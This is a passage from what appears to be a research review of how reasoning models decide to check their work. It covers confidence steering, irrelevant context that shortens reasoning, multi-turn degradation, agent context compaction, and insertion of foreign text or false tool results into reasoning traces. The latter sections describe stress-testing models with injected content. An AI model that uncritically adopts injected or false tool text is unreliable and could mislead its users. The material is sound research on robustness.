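| Olmo 3 32B | 58.5 points | 55.6 points | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 64.5 points | 64.1 points | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 74.4 points | 81.4 points | 6.1 | 0.6 |

The first two columns are in percentage points of probability, and the last two are on the scale from 0 to 9. The confidence direction controls backtracking about as well as the direction fitted to commitment, but the commitment direction barely changes stated confidence. The two directions are nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028.

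One explanation is that confidence influences a later step where the model chooses its next words, and that the commitment direction acts mainly on that step. In Olmo, the words most closely associated with the confidence direction include "flawless" at one end and "questionable" at the other. The words for the commitment direction include "However" and "But".

Stated confidence tends to rise during a trace, so the confidence direction could have captured only how far the model had got. To test this, Cheng and colleagues refitted the direction on high- and low-confidence proposals from similar positions. This removed 83% of the difference in position but kept 89% of the effect on backtracking.

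They also tested whether confident wording would have the same effect as steering. Replacing a proposal with a confidently worded one changed the probability of a backtracking word by at most 6 points, while steering at one token cut it by 48 to 71 points. However, adding a confident sentence after the proposal was more likely than steering to make the model finish within the next 128 tokens.

### Steering a whole trace

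A model that skips "Wait" can still reopen the problem a sentence later, so Cheng and colleagues also steered every token after a proposal. When they raised confidence after an earlier proposal, the models made 4.18 fewer further proposals on average and wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens. Lowering confidence led to 4.75 more proposals and about 2,500 more tokens. Accuracy changed little in either case, although raising confidence made Olmo less likely to recover from a wrong proposal (11% versus 16%).

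In one trace, Olmo proposes 107, the right answer to a competition problem, and then writes "But since this is an Olympiad problem, maybe the answer is smaller". With higher confidence, it proposes 107 again, affirms it and stops.

Steering from the first token was riskier. Weak steering towards confidence shortened responses by 8 to 20%, but Olmo's accuracy on AIME 2026 fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the model became too confident during early steps where it needed to backtrack. The AIME drop could be chance, since the test has only 30 problems and the 95% interval for the change is −13.3 to +2.5 points. Olmo's average loss of 2.3 points across all five tests is less likely to be chance, because its interval excludes zero. The other two models had smaller average losses that could be chance. When steering began only after 5,000 tokens, Olmo's average loss shrank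 to 0.7 points, but the reduction in length also shrank, from 15% to 7%.

These experiments show that confidence *can* control checking, but steering may push a model harder than its own signals do. Without steering, stated confidence was only weakly related to commitment, with a rank correlation of 0.15 across all proposals and 0.22 within a trace. Even a perfect relationship would have given only about 0.59 and 0.57, respectively, because most proposals are not final. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, the correlation across all proposals was about zero.

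Measuring activations along the confidence direction gave stronger correlations with commitment in Olmo (0.49) and Qwen (0.64), but none in R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Olmo and Qwen were trained with reinforcement learning, while R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was trained only to imitate reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning may strengthen the link between confidence and commitment, but the evidence is weak because only one of the models was trained by imitation alone.

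Models also sometimes give up and write that they have spent a long time on the problem and will go with their current answer. Low confidence does not always lead to more checking, so confidence is probably one of several influences.

### Where the habit comes from

Venhoff and colleagues built hybrids of base and reasoning models, in which they steered the base model towards a category of reasoning only where the two models predicted different next tokens. Their results suggest that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has.

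For models trained with reinforcement learning, the hybrid steered only about 5 to 12% of tokens. Both the timing and the category of steering mattered. In two of these models, the full method closed about 77% of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models. Choosing categories at random reduced this to 20 to 28%. Choosing positions at random reduced it to 28% in the larger model and made the smaller one slightly less accurate than the base model.

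The hybrid depends heavily on the reasoning model, which it consults at every token. Its results show that the base model can carry out many of the steps if something else determines when to take them, but not that the rule for timing them is simple. The categories cover reasoning in general, so the 77% does not measure checking alone.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*. They gave traces from R1-Distill-Llama-8B to its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and recorded the base model's activations 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, usually near the start of the preceding sentence. Adding a steering vector derived from these activations to the reasoning model reliably produced backtracking, but adding it to the base model did not. The vector did not directly raise the probability of "wait", so it seems to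 represent something more abstract that leads to backtracking only after reasoning training.

The vector is only part of the mechanism. It was active in much of the text, including many places without backtracking, and was sometimes inactive where the model did backtrack. Ward and colleagues suspect that several signals combine to cause backtracking. They tested only one reasoning model.

That model learned by imitation, and Venhoff's hybrid closed almost none of the gap for the same pair of models. The two results are compatible because Llama-3.1-8B appears to contain a signal that training can connect to backtracking, but steering it is not enough to produce the behaviour. It would therefore be wrong to assume that models that learn by imitation already had the whole ability and needed only a trigger.

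Checking can also depend on very few components. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the Countdown puzzle and could disable its self-checking by switching off as few as three attention heads. They found similar components in the base model and in a general reasoning model. However, the Countdown model wrote unusually uniform reasoning traces, so a general model may have more backup components for checking.

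### Separating the ability to check from the trigger

When a model misses an error, it may be unable to recognise it, or nothing may have prompted it to look. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these possibilities by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier output. The "blind spot" is:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's output ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

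Fourteen ordinary models corrected many errors in a user's message but missed the same errors in their own output. This blind spot averaged 64.5% across the models. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3% without training. Brief training on 5,306 reasoning traces reduced it by 76.0% in one model. Over 98% of those traces were not about mathematics, while the test errors were mathematical or arithmetical, so the training probably taught a general habit of checking.

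Qwen3-14B offers an even closer comparison because its reasoning and ordinary modes share the same weights. After an inserted error, it reached the right answer 84.3% of the time in reasoning mode and 11.7% in ordinary mode. Adding "Wait" in ordinary mode raised the latter rate to 86.8%. The model could therefore recover from the error in both modes, but in ordinary mode it seldom did so unprompted.

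Most reasoning models had little or no blind spot, though R1-Distill-Llama-8B had a large one on trivial questions. It reached the right answer 90.6% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 46.2% when it was in its own output, which gives a blind spot of 1 − 0.462 ÷ 0.906, or 0.49. On much harder mathematics problems, its blind spot was 0.005. The trivial questions may have been unlike the traces from which the model learned to check its work, but Tsui did not test that explanation. A larger model trained on the same kind of traces had a blind spot of 0.113 on the trivial questions.

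### The learned-trigger hypothesis

These findings suggest that checking may be fragile because models learn to check in response to cues that were useful during training, including their own confidence. In unfamiliar conditions, these cues could mislead a model into checking less, even though it could still check well if something prompted it to.

Qwen3-14B's two modes are the best evidence that a change of format can remove what triggers a model to check again while leaving its ability to do so intact. Cheng's steering experiments suggest a plausible mechanism, since anything that wrongly raised a model's confidence could make it stop too soon. Models also state higher confidence when irrelevant text surrounds a problem, which fits this mechanism but could have other causes.

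Other results suggest that models often lack the ability to recognise their errors. Gemma confirmed 68% of its wrong answers when told to judge them, so prompting it to check was not enough. Tsui also tested errors that models had made naturally, and the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of these when they appeared in a user's message. The models may have been unable to recognise some of the rest. Both results come from non-reasoning models, and reasoning models may do better.

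A model can also keep checking its work after an unusual intervention. At 90 points where R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had the right answer, Zhou and colleagues inserted a false statement that it had made an error, followed by a wrong answer. When they forced the model to answer immediately, it was right only 32.2% of the time. When they let it continue reasoning, it was right 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the insertion. This is evidence against a general weakness in unfamiliar conditions. But the inserted text began with "Wait" and mentioned rechecking, so it may have triggered the checks that corrected the answer.

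A direct test would place the same partial trace, containing a known error, in a familiar and an unfamiliar context. The tester would measure the model's confidence and its chance of backtracking in each, then add "Wait" and count how often the model found the error. If the hypothesis is right, the model should backtrack less often on its own in the unfamiliar context but find the error equally often after "Wait". If it also found the error less often after "Wait", the unfamiliar context would have damaged its ability to check, which would contradict the hypothesis. If backtracking fell while confidence stayed the same, a learned trigger could still be responsible, but confidence would not explain why the trigger failed.

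## How irrelevant context reduces checking

Rodionov and colleagues came closest to running such a test. They gave reasoning models the same problems in different contexts, and in one experiment they held the trace fixed and changed only the context. Irrelevant context made the models stop sooner. It also made checking less useful when the models were forced to do it, which a missing trigger alone would not explain. The first version of their paper, from April 2026, reported traces up to 50% shorter than for the same problem alone, and the latest version reports up to 74%.

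### The same problem in four settings

Each model was tested on each problem in four settings: alone, paired with a second problem, after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare labelled as old data, and as the second question in a conversation.

Rodionov and colleagues chose Shakespeare because a model can easily tell that the plays have nothing to do with the problem, so it has no reason to search them for clues. They tested five models (Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Kimi K2 Thinking), mainly on GPQA-Diamond and on IMOAnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad mathematics problems with short answers. Each model could write up to 80,000 tokens of reasoning, and almost every response ended well before that limit, so the models did not run out of tokens.

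After the Shakespeare text, three of the models wrote a third to a half less on the olympiad problems and got fewer of them right:

| IMOAnswerBench | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Tokens alone | Tokens after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |

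The largest drops in accuracy came from the two-problem condition. Each problem appeared once in first place and once in second, and the table shows how many percentage points each position cost:

| IMOAnswerBench | Accuracy alone | Points lost as first of two | Points lost as second of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 7.7 | 16.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 10.0 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 14.5 | 17.0 |
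| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 6.8 | 12.8 |

These drops are the weakest evidence about irrelevant context because the model also has to solve the second problem. Dividing its effort between two tasks may make it do worse on both, even if the extra text itself has no effect. Formatting could matter too. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, gpt-oss-120b solved 89% of problems presented alone, but in the two-problem condition it solved 51% of the first problems and 86% of the second. A gap that large may have more to do with putting two programs in one response than with checking.

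The effect has exceptions. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote slightly longer traces in the multi-turn condition than when given the problem alone, and Gemini 3 Flash's score on GPQA-Diamond did not change when the problem followed the Shakespeare text. Shorter traces also sometimes lower scores only slightly. On LiveCodeBench with long input, Qwen3.5-27B wrote 24% less and lost 2 points, and gpt-oss-120b wrote 33% less and lost 1 point. In the multi-turn condition, Qwen's traces shrank by 73% and its accuracy fell from 87% to 81%.

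### Less work after the first answer

To see which part of the trace shrinks, Rodionov and colleagues found where the first candidate answer appeared in traces on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. Qwen3-32B, an older model they used for most of their closer analysis, reached its first candidate after 797 tokens when the problem stood alone and after 698 when text from Shakespeare preceded it. With the Shakespeare text, the trace was 12.4% shorter up to the first candidate and 36.1% shorter after it.

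In the two newer models, the reduction is even more concentrated after the first candidate answer. Qwen3.5-27B wrote 10% less before its first candidate and 51% less after it, while Gemma 4 31B wrote 3% less before and 54% less after. The models therefore work towards an answer much as before, but put far less effort into it once they have it. The sentence labels are consistent with this. In the Shakespeare condition, Qwen3-32B was more likely to end the trace immediately after stating a final answer, and a smaller proportion of its sentences checked work or expressed doubt.

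The inserted text did not sidetrack the models. Qwen3-32B mentioned it in only a handful of traces. One of these traces briefly raises the possibility that a geometry problem is related to *Coriolanus*, rejects it, and continues with the problem.

### The same trace in a different context

The resampling test shows whether context suppresses checking directly, not only by changing the earlier reasoning. In it, Qwen3-32B regenerated the last 64 tokens of its own traces with different text before the problem.

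The model finished its reasoning in 21% of the new endings when given the problem alone, and in 46% when irrelevant context came first. The share of endings in which it wrote "Wait" fell from 11% to 5%. In one trace, the model counts the divisors of 196 and correctly gets 9. It then proposes to check once more when given the problem alone, but writes out its final answer when 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare come before the problem.

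This is the strongest evidence in the study, since nothing differs except text that the model has every reason to ignore. It is less uniform across models than the headline figures suggest, however. The table gives the share of endings in which two newer models finished, starting from traces they had written for the problem alone:

| Context when the model resumes | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
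| Problem alone | 12.2% | 35.0% |
| Shakespeare first | 14.8% | 35.5% |
| One earlier exchange | 18.8% | 56.8% |
| Four earlier exchanges | 28.8% | 60.7% |

An earlier conversation clearly affects both models, and a longer one affects them more. Shakespeare's text has little effect on Gemma in this test of the last 64 tokens, although it cut what Gemma wrote after its first answer by more than half. Gemma's loss of checking with Shakespeare probably begins earlier in the trace, where the test can't detect it.

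Stated confidence rises in the same conditions. Rodionov and colleagues interrupted Qwen3-32B's traces and had the model rate its partial solution on a ten-class scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It gave the top rating to 62.0% of the traces when the prompt contained only the problem. For the same traces, the share was 68.0% after 128 tokens of Shakespeare, 78.4% after an earlier exchange and 90.4% after 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare. The share still rose when they interrupted the traces halfway, from 38.0% to 57.8%.

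The model almost always chose between the top two classes, so these large changes in the share correspond to modest changes in confidence. Still, the direction of the changes is consistent and fits the confidence signal that Cheng and colleagues used to suppress backtracking. Rodionov and colleagues measured the model's stated confidence and did not examine its activations, so it is unknown whether irrelevant text acts through that signal.

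With only the problem as context, Qwen3-32B gave its top rating to 62.0% of the traces it had written in that condition but to 41.2% of those it had written after Shakespeare. Without the extra text, the model apparently detects that the traces written after Shakespeare have less support. When 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare came first, it gave the top rating to 85.4% of those same traces.

### Easy problems and overthinking

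Some of the lost checking was surely useless, because models often recheck an answer that they never change. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) finds that five models wrote 41 to 52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching their final answer. *Concise-9B* (2026) reports that the answer stopped changing before the end of the reasoning in 83 to 88% of traces, and within the first 36% of it in half of all traces. If irrelevant context removed only this excess reasoning, it would shorten traces without making answers worse.

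Rodionov and colleagues accept that shorter traces could reduce overthinking on easy problems, but they found that the losses in accuracy were concentrated on problems of medium and high difficulty. A good stopping rule would distinguish easy problems from harder ones and use more tokens where they help. The Shakespeare text gives the model no information about difficulty, yet it also shortens the reasoning on hard problems.

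*Concise-9B* also gives reason not to assume that every lost check was useful. In traces that ended with a wrong answer, about 59% of the reasoning came after the model had settled on that answer, and more checking of that sort would not have helped. The shortening is therefore only loosely related to the loss of accuracy, as the attempts at repair show more clearly.

### Three attempts at repair

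Irrelevant context shortens reasoning traces almost as much when the prompt includes the simplest fix, a request for more effort. Rodionov and colleagues tested this with a prompt written for DeepSeek-V4 that calls for maximum reasoning effort and instructs the model to test its logic against every edge case. The Shakespeare text shortened gpt-oss-120b's traces by 51% with both the standard prompt and the high-effort one. For Qwen3.5-27B, the reduction was 43% with the standard prompt and 44% with the high-effort one, and for Gemma it was 32% with either.

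Changes in accuracy did not track changes in trace length. With Shakespeare placed before the problem, the demanding prompt raised Qwen's score from 67.8% to 70.5%, although its traces became slightly shorter, and raised Gemma's from 67.0% to 70.9%, recovering a good part of the accuracy the two models had lost. The score for gpt-oss-120b fell from 64.0% to 61.8%. On 400 problems, a change of 2 or 3 points could be due to chance. The prompt may therefore help some models a little, but it does not restore checking.

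Rodionov and colleagues used a more forceful method to prompt checking. They added "Wait, let's check everything again." to the end of traces from the Shakespeare condition, then let the model continue with the Shakespeare text either kept or removed.

| IMOAnswerBench | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| After Shakespeare, no intervention | 67.0% | 67.8% |
| "Wait" added, Shakespeare kept | 68.3% | 68.5% |
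| "Wait" added, Shakespeare removed | 71.8% | 69.3% |
| Problem alone throughout | 72.7% | 74.5% |

Both models gain more from the forced check when the irrelevant text is removed, and they also reason for longer before answering again. If irrelevant text only removed the trigger for checking, supplying the trigger should have worked equally well in both cases. The result therefore counts against the purest form of the learned-trigger hypothesis, because irrelevant text seems to make checks weaker as well as rarer. The evidence is thin, since the two versions of the "Wait" test differ by 3.5 points for Gemma and only 0.8 for Qwen. The test is also not quite direct, because the traces contained whatever errors the models had made rather than a known error inserted on purpose.

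Qwen retains most of its loss even after a forced check in a clean context. Its reasoning trace from the Shakespeare condition probably went wrong earlier, in ways that a final review seldom catches. Gemma recovers most of its loss after the same check, so the missing final review may account for most of its problem.

The third repair changes the model. Rodionov and colleagues took a version of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, that had learned to reason by imitation, and trained it further on a tenth of the original examples. They randomly either left each example unchanged or put up to 16,000 tokens of other text before it, which could be a passage of Shakespeare, one unrelated exchange or several.

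On MATH-500, the original model's traces were 29 to 40% shorter with irrelevant context than without it. After the extra training they were only 2 to 9% shorter, even in tests with twice as much irrelevant text as any training example. A small amount of training restored most of the length, which suggests that unfamiliarity with such context is a large part of the cause. The training did much less to reduce the loss of accuracy. With 32,000 tokens of earlier conversation, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 89.1% for the original model and from 96.1% to 89.8% for the retrained one, a slightly larger loss. In the other two tests, the losses shrank by less than a percentage point.

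After retraining, the model's traces returned to their usual length but did not regain all of their usefulness. Rodionov and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to imitate checking than to make the checks work when context is added. They compared the retrained model only with the original, not with one given the same amount of extra training on clean examples, so part of the improvement may come from the additional training itself. The retraining also raised the score when there was no irrelevant context.

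### How much is due to length alone

Sixty-four thousand tokens of Shakespeare are long as well as irrelevant, and length alone can hurt performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian et al., 2025) isolated the effect of length by splitting short problems into a description and a question and putting filler between the two. It measured separately whether the model could recite the problem word for word and whether it could solve it.

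With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge questions perfectly, yet its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%, so the difficulty was evidently not in finding the information. Accuracy still dropped when Du and colleagues replaced the filler essays with blank spaces. They then prevented the model from attending to the filler at all, which left only the greater distance between description and question. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's score on school arithmetic fell from 86.1% to 66.5%.

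The larger commercial models of the time held up better. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school arithmetic and Gemini 2.0 gained 6. A Claude model fell from 82.2% to 14.6% on the general-knowledge questions. That is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model was probably failing to answer in the required form. None of the five models was a reasoning model, and all are old by the standards of late 2026.

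In Rodionov and colleagues' experiments, the kind of context evidently mattered as well as its length. Just 128 tokens of Shakespeare raised Qwen3-32B's confidence, and Gemma stopped much sooner after a single earlier exchange but not after thousands of tokens of Shakespeare. Du's results may still explain why forced checks and retraining did not fully restore accuracy. If distance or length weakens each step of reasoning a little, adding more steps will not make up for all of the loss.

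The effect seems to depend little on whether the context comes from the same field as the problem. When Rodionov and colleagues replaced Shakespeare with lemmas and proofs from olympiad mathematics, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-27B shortened their traces and lost accuracy by about the same amounts as before. The researchers had not chosen the lemmas to help with the particular problem, so context that contains part of the solution might have a different effect.

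Du and colleagues also tested a fix in which the model first recites the relevant information, then solves the problem from that recitation in a new, short context. On school arithmetic with about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. Some of the gain is unrelated to length, because the same procedure added almost 6 points without filler. For GPT-4o, the gain was at most 4 points on a standard test of long inputs. The method also depends on the model identifying which parts of its context are relevant, which is easy when the context is one problem surrounded by essays but harder in most real work.

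What happens inside the model remains unclear. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) deleted single words from the context of four Qwen and Gemma models and noted which deletions changed the next word the model would write. The models often labeled these influential words irrelevant, in 31 to 80% of cases for the Qwen models and 11 to 46% for the Gemma models. Suppressing the most influential word that the model had labeled irrelevant raised accuracy on a mathematics test by up to 8.9 points.

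Small, apparently meaningless pieces of text can therefore steer a model's reasoning without the model being able to report it. This makes it less surprising that a Shakespeare passage makes models stop sooner even though they rarely mention it. But deleting an "and" also makes a sentence ungrammatical, which might itself change the next word, and none of this shows how a long irrelevant passage suppresses a check.

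### Earlier turns in a conversation

In real use, prompts rarely contain an irrelevant play, but long conversations are common. The best-known study of them, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), tests a different difficulty. It splits complete instructions into pieces and has a simulated user reveal one piece per turn. In one example, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

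Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance fell by 39% when models received the instruction in pieces over a conversation instead of all at once. Their best attempts got only 16% worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task more than doubled. Models tended to answer too early, assume the details they were missing, and keep building on those assumptions after the actual details arrived.

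Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the other models. Their replies were about a third longer on average, and Laban and colleagues suspect that longer replies contain more assumptions. This failure looks almost opposite to the one Rodionov and colleagues describe. In their multi-turn condition, the model gets a complete problem and an unrelated earlier question, so it doesn't need to assume anything, and the trouble is that it thinks too little.

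One of Laban's extra experiments comes closer to it. At the end of some conversations, the user restated every piece of the task in a single message. The model then had the same information as in runs that opened with a single message listing every piece, but its context also contained the earlier conversation.

| Average over four tasks | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete original instruction | 86.8% | 93.0% |
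| All pieces in one opening message | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| One piece per turn | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| One piece per turn, earlier pieces repeated each time | 61.8% | 65.3% |
| One piece per turn, then a full restatement | 66.5% | 76.6% |

The earlier conversation lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by 18 points and GPT-4o's by 14 (second row versus last). These turns were relevant to the task, since they contained the model's own premature answers, and those answers may be what made them harmful.

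*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested this by removing the model's replies and keeping only the user's messages. On 48 arithmetic tasks given piece by piece, GPT-4o-mini got 69% right with its own replies in view and 90% without them. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 6% to 35% when its replies were removed. A third model also improved, but the difference could be due to chance. Removing the replies also shortens the context, so Şenol does not attribute the whole difference to what the replies contained.

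Even a complete question is harder for models to answer inside a dialogue. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (Kartáč, Lango and Dušek, 2026) tested eight models on the same travel problems, both in isolation and as the last question in a conversation with a booking assistant. All eight did noticeably worse in conversation, and the paper attributes most of the gap to the presence of multiple turns, with smaller contributions from the assistant's role and its tools. In one example, the user wants the last train that arrives before sunset. The model answers correctly in isolation, but in the dialogue it gives sunset as 9:20 pm and recommends a train while stating in the same sentence that it arrives at 9:27, a mistake that rereading the answer once would have caught.

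Newer models still have these problems, although some do well in certain settings. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) repeats Laban's approach with eight more recent models and finds an average loss of 36.3 points when a task arrives over several turns. Further discussion that added no new requirement also tended to lower performance in all eight. Yet GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 kept at least 85% accuracy in every multi-turn coding condition. Developers have put much effort into training models for long coding sessions, so this fits the evidence from Olmo that practice in a setting reduces the loss there.

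### Agents and the clearing of context

An agent is a model that works through a task by taking actions and reading the results. As it works, its context fills with old plans, file contents, failed attempts and finished subtasks, which are the kind of material that should reduce checking. Rodionov and colleagues leave agents to future work. Later studies provide only indirect evidence, and their findings are mixed.

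*Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (Cao and Xie, 2026) comes closest to testing this. Cao and Xie asked R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to solve 64 independent multiplications in one response, so each finished problem became irrelevant context for the rest. Accuracy fell from around 80% at the start to below 5% at the end. Problems the model never reached counted as wrong, so the drop includes failures to keep track of the list as well as arithmetic errors.

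They then cut the trace every 2,048 tokens and let the model continue from the original question and at most 256 tokens of carried-over text. This prevented the collapse, whichever text they carried over:

| What the model keeps at each cut | Answers correct |
|---|---|
| Everything (no cut) | 46.9% |
| The last 256 tokens, word for word | 74.0% |
| A summary from an untrained model, plus the last 128 tokens | 72.9% |
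| A summary from a trained model, plus the last 128 tokens | 82.2% |
| A rule-written note of progress, plus the last 128 tokens | 87.5% |

Copying the last few lines worked as well as an untrained summary, so most of the benefit evidently came from removing the old text. On competition mathematics, where earlier reasoning matters, the trained summaries raised accuracy by 10 points when the model could write 128,000 tokens.

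Compaction replaces a long history with a shorter one. According to *Slipstream* (2026), it is now the dominant approach in long-running agents, which often compact well before their context window is full. If irrelevant context suppresses checking, compaction seems like a natural remedy, and it works very well under ideal conditions. In 100-turn dialogues that required a model to track budgets or stock, Şenol found that accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns. When a program replaced the history with an exact summary of the current state, accuracy stayed 52 to 59 percentage points higher. However, that summary was always correct, whereas an agent has to write its own and may make mistakes.

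Real summaries lose information. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) takes long tasks that an agent had completed, compacts the context partway through, and lets the agent continue. Twelve leading models averaged 56.7%, and the best, Claude Opus 5, reached 68.5%. Compaction may not explain the whole shortfall, because an agent might fail some of these tasks on a second attempt even with its full history. But the quality of the summary clearly matters. In *CompactionRL* (2026), changing only the model that writes an agent's summaries changed task performance a great deal.

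The timing of compaction also matters. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that an agent that waits until its context is nearly full has already worked for many steps with stale and mistaken text, while one that compacts at fixed intervals may do so in the middle of a subgoal. In one case, a fixed-interval summary erased four facts that the agent had already verified, so it had to guess. The agents in *T1* (2026) also lost information when, at one point in training, nearly all attempts at a full summary failed. They kept only a scrap of their history and repeated finished work, which raised the average task length from 22 turns to 30. When an agent does more work after compaction, the cause may therefore be lost memory rather than greater care.

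Agents also differ in whether they benefit from discarding old reasoning. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) reports that compressing it raised average reward slightly, from 0.699 to 0.718, while cutting input by a quarter. But in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026), small Qwen models did 2 to 5% better at using tools over several turns when they kept their earlier reasoning. Both differences are small. Old reasoning may contain the purpose of the next step in some tasks but nothing useful in others.

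More surprisingly, compaction can itself reduce checking. In *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?*, Hristov (2026) had a language model rewrite an agent's earlier reasoning as terse notes and left the rest of the history unchanged. Without being asked to be brief, the agent then wrote less reasoning in 151 of 172 comparisons, typically 20 to 50% less depending on the model. Its success rate hardly changed, from 165 of 174 runs with the original history to 166 with the compact one.

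Hristov then compared how a DeepSeek model behaved with the original history and with the compact one, when it already had a candidate program and the same test results in both. Among successful runs, the model reasoned at length before submitting in 61.1% of those with the original history and in none of those with the compact one. The program was already good in these selected runs, so the missing verification did no harm, but it might on a harder task. A model seems to copy the style of its earlier reasoning, including the absence of doubt in terse notes.

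Rewriting an agent's earlier reasoning can also harm its performance. When Hristov paraphrased that reasoning without changing its length, later reasoning stayed about as long, but successful runs fell from 68 to 59 out of 69. Compaction may remove distracting text but also lose an important qualification.

In one experiment, described in *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026), irrelevant text increased checking. The experiment replaced the notes in an agent's compacted history with invented notes about things outside its task. In all 20 runs, the agent looked up more information than it did with the proper notes, and it also looked up more than an agent with no notes. The invented notes may have increased checking, unlike the text of a Shakespeare play, because they resemble facts about the task and conflict with what the agent sees, which gives it something to investigate.

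Agents do not necessarily stop checking their work when their context fills up. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) finds that agents working at a computer's command line almost always verify a finished solution, by running the program or inspecting its output, although their basic instructions do not ask for it. A count of sentences that express doubt would miss these actions, and a model could write fewer such sentences while running just as many tests. The finding does not show whether agents verify less thoroughly late in a long task.

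An agent's short trace can reflect a sensible use of effort rather than suppressed checking. In *Reason to Play* (2026), DeepSeek V3.2 reasons at length when a game begins or something new happens, and briefly while it carries out a plan it has already made. But a failing agent can look similar from the outside. In *Geometry of Divergence*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tracked three models over long interactions and found that their activations tended to settle into a narrower range in failed attempts than in successful ones, though the difference on airline-booking tasks could be due to chance. When they used such signals to decide at which turns the agent should reason at length, its success rate on a test of customer-service tasks rose from 24.1% to 39.6%, and it used 11% fewer tokens.

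## Recovery when the reasoning trace is altered

Reasoning models check their work less when a problem is surrounded by irrelevant text. But when text is inserted into the reasoning trace itself, they usually express more doubt and often recover the right answer. The recovery rate depends heavily on the test. After unrelated reasoning was inserted, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B recovered on 94% of mathematics problems in one study and 21% in another.

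Both studies use thought injection, with text that comes from another source or from the model's own work on a different problem. (In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), an "injected thought" is something else, a vector added to the model's activations.)

### Tools as a source of foreign text

Users can't normally edit a model's trace, but tools often add text to it. Many reasoning models run a search or a program partway through their reasoning, and the result is inserted into the trace. If the result is wrong, the model has to detect the error and disregard the result, much as it must in an injection experiment.

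Models often fail to recover when a tool returns a false result. *When Tools Lie* (2026) tested models on mathematics problems with tools that returned plausible but false results. Accuracy fell from 100% to 72.4% for Anthropic's Haiku and to 81.5% for Sonnet, with about 30 trials per condition. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), models solved 85 to 94% of problems unaided but adopted a false result on 49 to 60% of the problems they could otherwise answer correctly.

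Models also err by trusting their own reasoning over a tool's output. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) covers more than 32,000 cases of mathematical reasoning with tools. In 40 to 60% of the cases with wrong answers, the model's reasoning conflicted with the tool's output, and in over half of the conflicts the model followed its own reasoning.

Tool output is usually labeled as such, and a model often has good reason to trust a calculator over its own arithmetic. Thought injection inserts unlabeled text into the model's reasoning trace, so it tests whether the model will reconsider text that looks like its own.

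### One problem under two protocols

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, illustrate their method with a problem about a two-digit number. Writing a 5 in front of the number gives a three-digit number that is 12 less than nine times the original. If the number is *N*, then 500 + *N* = 9*N* − 12, so 8*N* = 512 and *N* = 64. Their test has four stages:

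1. The model solves the problem, and the testers split its trace into steps at the blank lines.
2. They cut the trace at 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of its length. In this short trace, the 30% point leaves two steps. The first restates the problem and the second introduces a symbol for the number.
3. They alter the last remaining step. In one version, they replace it with a sentence about how bias enters machine-learning models.
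4. The model continues from there eight separate times. If at least five of the eight continuations end in 64, the model is "majority robust" on this problem.

In the published example, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B briefly follows the new topic and mentions facial recognition. It then writes that it has gone off track and returns to the two-digit number.

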